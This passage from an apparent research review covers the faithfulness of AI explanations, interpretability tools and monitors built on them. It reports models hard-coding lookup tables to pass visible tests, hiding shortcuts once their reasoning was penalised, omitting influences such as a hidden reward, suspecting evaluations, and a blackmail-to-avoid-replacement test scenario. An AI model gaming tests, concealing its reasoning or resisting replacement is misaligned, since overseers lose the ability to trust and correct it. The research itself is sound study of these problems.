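For explanations, one of the outputs being compared is the model's description of itself. If its reasoning presents a factor as decisive, researchers can change that factor and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. This check often requires no ground truth, and Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two outputs conflict is much easier than writing the right output. Comparing outputs would also let researchers treat flattery, factual contradictions and unfaithful reasoning as versions of one problem and use the same training tools for all three.

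Pres and colleagues worry most that a model could become consistent in a useless way. A model that answers "undetermined" to every question, and always explains that the evidence is unclear, will rarely contradict itself. They would therefore combine consistency with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. They also acknowledge that consistency could reduce performance on tasks that call for flexibility. They cite 2026 work by Africa and Mani, which found that consistency training can amplify flattery in models built for the purpose.

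Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies here too, and training for consistency could make a misleading explanation harder to expose. The proposal is more convincing when the comparison includes a measured effect on the answer, as in Hase and Potts' experiments, than when a model only has to agree with its own earlier text.

### Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

A different approach is to leave the reward alone and change what the model learns from it. When a reasoning model earns a reward, ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the answer, including any direct route from the prompt that bypasses the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to weaken that direct route. They want the prompt to reveal almost nothing more about the answer once the reasoning is known:

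*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0,

where *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer. The expression on the left, conditional mutual information, measures how much *P* still tells us about *A* for someone who already knows *C*.

One method hides the prompt from the answer while the algorithm calculates how to update the weights. Another, called CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the update. Both methods change only which behaviors training reinforces. Neither forces the answer to depend on the reasoning, because the model can still read the whole prompt whenever it generates text.

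The researchers first trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. With the new methods, it mentioned them much more often. However, the researchers counted a mention whenever the hint's value appeared in the reasoning. If a hint gave 32 and the model wrote "the result is 32", that counted, although a reader couldn't tell where the number came from.

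A second task gives clearer evidence. Models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They soon learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected outputs, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never revealed the lookup table in their reasoning, but with CoT Gradient they revealed it much more often. They still continued to cheat.

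In a third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. Models trained the ordinary way and with CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the model acknowledged the hints less often. With CoT Gradient, explicit acknowledgement stayed stable, and the share of cases in which the reasoning at least reflected the hint rose to around 90%. This is better evidence of generalisation than Cheah and colleagues or Hase and Potts found when going from one of their kinds of change to another, because the training here contained no hints.

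Jia and colleagues' structural measures also improved, but there is little evidence for those measures. The main check was whether the measures ranked Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases, above a DeepSeek model that did so in 54.3%. One measure got the order wrong, and a worthless measure would have a 50% chance of getting it right because there were only two models to rank.

### When training penalises the reasoning itself

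In Jia and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training made models less open about hints and lookup tables, even though the reward did not penalise openness. Penalising the reasoning can make this worse. Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

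Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid this kind of penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

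Cheah and colleagues' reward also puts pressure on the text, but in the opposite direction, because the model loses its reward when it leaves out an influential factor. This works only if the experimenters know the factor was influential. If they never tested a factor, the reward is the same whether or not the model mentions it. The trained models transferred poorly from one kind of insertion to another, which suggests that they would often leave such factors out.

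## 2025 to 2026: comparing explanations with the model's internal activity

A model can mention everything that influenced its answer and still misdescribe how it used that information. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic documented a simple case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

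The researchers had traced the sum with an attribution graph, a map of how features inside the network contribute to each other and to the answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to occur with something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 5. The graph showed two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and activated a feature for numbers ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

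Most of the earlier tests would miss this. Changing any digit changes the answer, and the explanation accounts for all four digits. A reader who applies the schoolbook method to other sums will also predict the model's answers, as long as the model gets them right. The explanation is wrong only about the intermediate steps, and the researchers could see that only by looking inside the network. An attribution graph traces only part of the computation. The researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses, which they test by altering features and observing the output.

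### Which internal states matter to the answer and the explanation?

Someone has to interpret each attribution graph. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a score that researchers can compute automatically. It uses activations, the lists of numbers with which a network represents each token at each layer (stage of processing). Their technique, activation patching, has three steps:

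1. The model answers the original question, and the researchers store its activations.
2. They replace a few words so that the answer changes, and record how probable the original answer still is.
3. They run the altered question again, but put one stored activation back in place.

The effect of that activation is

effect = *p*(original answer, with the activation restored) − *p*(original answer, without it).

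Suppose the model gives "to take credit" a probability of 80% when Jordan secretly stays late and 10% when he does so openly. If restoring one activation raises the 10% to 50%, that activation has an effect of 40 points. The researchers repeat this for every layer and for every token from the replaced words onwards to build a grid of effects on the answer. They then build a second grid for the words of the explanation. The score, Causal Faithfulness (CaF), is the cosine similarity of the two grids, so it resembles CC-SHAP but also compares layers. Despite its name, CaF doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the explanation's text. The explanations here are all post-hoc.

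Yeo and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, on 100 items from each of three data sets. Average scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51. On CoS-E and ComVE, the chat version scored higher than the base version at every size, which they take as a sign that tuning makes explanations more faithful. However, the base models saw three worked examples in each prompt and the chat models saw none, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

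They also argue that patching identifies important words better than Shapley values do. In one experiment with ComVE, they swapped a few words to turn an illogical sentence into a logical one. Patching gave the swapped words more importance than the rest in nearly 95% of cases, while Shapley values did so in only 12% with the logical sentence. The experiment's design favours patching, because the two versions of the question differ only in the swapped words and any effect patching measures must come from them.

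The score depends on which states the researchers compare. For the largest base model on CoS-E, CaF was 0.43 when they combined the layers and compared tokens, but 0.19 when they combined the tokens and compared layers. A model may also store the same information in several places. Restoring one copy could then have little effect even if the model normally uses that copy, just as deleting one "great" from a review may change nothing.

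CaF also doesn't take the meaning of the explanation into account. For a CoS-E question about what kind of parents make the happiest child, both versions of the largest model chose "loving couple". The chat version's explanation, that a loving couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment, scored 0.56. The base version's explanation scored higher, at 0.70. It was that birth, the act of sex and adoption are related to parents, but that "loving couple" best describes parents.

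Bhan and colleagues (2026) compare the content of explanations with the model's internal activity. Their method, NeuroFaith, identifies the concepts an explanation names and tests whether the model's internal representations of those concepts influence its answer. If an explanation cites secrecy, for example, the researchers look for activity that represents secrecy and intervene on it. Finding the right states is even more important here, because a truthful explanation will appear unfaithful if the researchers look in the wrong layer or their tool for recognising secrecy is inaccurate.

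### Training models to report on their own computations

Researchers can also use internal measurements as training material. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to write three kinds of description, and used existing interpretability techniques to decide which descriptions were correct:

| What the model describes | What the description should match |
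|---|---|
| A feature | The information that the feature encodes |
| The causal structure of its activations | The effects of intervening on those activations |
| The influence of an input token | The token's effect on the output |

After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds with some success. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable.

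This comparison is fairer than the earlier one that swapped explanations between models, because here the other model had learned about its target, so it is better evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own internals. The advantage could still arise simply because two networks encode the same information differently and a model learns descriptions of its own encoding more easily. That would be real access, but it wouldn't mean that the model observes its reasoning as it happens.

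The accuracy of these reports also depends on the techniques that supplied the labels. If a technique mislabels a feature, the model learns to repeat the mistake, and a test that uses the same technique marks the mistake as correct. The risk is smaller when the model reports how an input token influenced its output, since researchers can remove the token and see whether the output changes.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, according to randomly generated weights. Because the researchers had set the weights, they could check the models' explanations against them. A model might learn to value natural light in a flat highly and quiet surroundings only slightly. The training examples contained choices but never stated the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute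 mattered to them, the reports matched the weights well above chance. Further training on correct reports made the reports more accurate, including for decisions that this training had not covered.

Because the weights were random, a model couldn't report them accurately by repeating what people usually care about. That rules out the simplest version of Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument that a self-explanation is only a plausible guess. But a weight describes a tendency across many choices and doesn't give the reason for any one of them.

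### Asking one model about another's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In the leading example in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the model under investigation has learned to play Taboo. It has to get the user to guess the word "tree" without writing it. The oracle identifies both the goal and the secret word from the model's activations.

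Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles to answer questions about conversations, perform classification tasks, and predict the text surrounding an activation. Even oracles with narrow training generalised well to unfamiliar settings, and more varied training improved them further. The researchers can check an answer such as "tree" because they know which word the model was hiding.

Still, a correct answer doesn't show that the oracle found the word in the activations. If the model has already told the user to think of something with bark and leaves, the oracle might reconstruct that sentence from the activations and then solve the riddle itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. A better test would use a question that a reader of the full text couldn't answer.

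The question can also lead the oracle to invent an answer. When researchers at Anthropic trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by as much as 10 percentage points. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, they asked one oracle why the model had given its answer. It produced an unrelated story about choosing a memorable brand name. The researchers had trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made such failures more common.

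### Translating activations into text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers present a method that needs neither questions nor correct answers. They train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from this description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward.

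The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

FVE = 1 − *E*‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / *E*‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction, *h̄* the average activation, and *E* an average over many cases. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

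The reward doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned to gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This keeps the text readable, but the verbaliser also learns in advance what a model's thoughts are supposed to look like. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

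#### Finding what a model left out

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. In an attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which supported this account.

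In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The descriptions referred to a user whose first language was Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the reply. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, which they could look for without relying on the descriptions. They found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

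#### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

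The reconstruction score can't prevent this, because a false detail may still improve the reconstruction. Naming the wrong Korean source, for example, still indicates that the passage concerns Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual claims by deleting them from the description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

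Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and distrust isolated details. But they could verify only claims about the passage, so it is unknown whether the same rules apply to claims about what a model is planning or suspects.

They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

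#### Changing the description to change the answer

An activation can contain information that the model never uses, so even an accurate description of it doesn't show why the model gave its answer. To test whether the described information influences the answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference between the two to the model's activity.

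The researchers first tried this on a couplet that Opus 4.6 had to complete. The first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was planning to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were incoherent.

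Here too, the result depended on which internal state the researchers chose. Replacing the activation, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

A second experiment resembles a hint test. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal activity and applied the resulting difference to that activity. The model gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change to its activity had less effect.

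This is stronger evidence than the rhyme example, because the edit didn't contain the new answer. It suggests that the verbaliser had identified a reason that the model's own text left out. However, the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

#### What the descriptions miss

An FVE of 0.7 means the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation in the activations, and nobody knows how much of that 30% matters to the model's answers. The description also covers only one token at one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores responses during training. At a layer just before the middle of the network, the descriptions mentioned reward models. At a layer two-thirds of the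 way through, they mentioned specific flaws but not reward models.

In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Surprisingly, the verbaliser missed this more often than a simple reading of the transcript did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't mention an evaluation.

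The verbaliser detected signs of suspicion at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's text contained none. To check these results, the researchers made the prompts more realistic, which should reduce suspicion, and the rate fell or stayed the same. They also added internal activity associated with being tested, which should increase suspicion, and the rate rose.

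The realistic prompts are weaker evidence, because the verbaliser might infer from traces of the text that a scenario looks artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this less likely than with a model that can read the whole conversation, since the verbaliser receives only one activation. Adding activity while leaving the prompt unchanged better tests whether the verbaliser reads the model's state. Neither test shows that the rate accurately measures how strongly the model suspects an evaluation.

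### From complete accounts to imperfect translations

When someone uses text from a verbaliser or an oracle to explain an answer, that text becomes another natural language explanation and needs the same scrutiny as a self-explanation. *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods* (Africa, 2026) sums up the debate: such tools help to generate hypotheses but can't yet support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Africa calls the existing evidence circular or anecdotal. That is a reasonable objection to judging the tools by whether their output seems insightful, but it is too harsh on experiments where editing a description changed the answer in the predicted direction.

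Africa also points out that the explaining model and the model under study share training data and internal representations, so they may share blind spots. For example, the altered version of Claude 3.5 Haiku had been trained on a fictional Oxford study of reward models, and the verbaliser's output sometimes named that study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it could have drawn on its own memory as well as the activation. Either source is useful to an auditor looking for hidden knowledge, but only information from the activation is evidence of what produced a particular response.

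Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools of this kind. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety work immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey says the shift is urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

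Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more optimistic about complete accounts, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that researchers can already understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In one older image model, almost no neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable, but ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. If this holds for language models generally, explanations would become easier to check, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer, as they did with the two paths for 36 + 59.

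Lindsey reports that translating activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. The compute required is one obstacle, because a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and false alarms are another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions as showing suspicion that the session was an evaluation, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. At that rate, a monitor would flag about 4,000 of every 100,000 sessions, and someone would need another way to check which flags were correct.
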